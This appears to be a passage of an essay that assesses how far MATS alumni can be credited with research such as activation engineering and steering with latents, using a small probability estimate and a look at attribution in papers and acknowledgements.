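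Finding a former MATS scholar on a lab's paper is also less surprising than it looks. Suppose that one in ten people who could have worked on such a paper had been through the programme. A team of six, chosen without regard to this, would include at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47

The one-in-ten figure is invented, but MATS says that 75% of its alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security, and the field is small. One alumnus among OpenAI's six core contributors is roughly what one might expect by chance.

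MATS makes a broader claim, that its fellows helped develop activation engineering, representation engineering, SAEs and the study of emergent misalignment. CAA and the refusal study support this for activation engineering. But the claim is only that fellows helped, and others contributed too, including the Center for AI Safety and the universities behind the 2023 paper on representation engineering. The claim appears on a page meant to attract applicants, so MATS has an interest in presenting its alumni as influential.

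A statement of who proposed each experiment, like the one in the refusal paper, would be stronger evidence. OpenAI's acknowledgements list dozens of people without identifying who suggested steering with latents, so we can't tell from them whether Makelov brought the idea with him or found it already in use.
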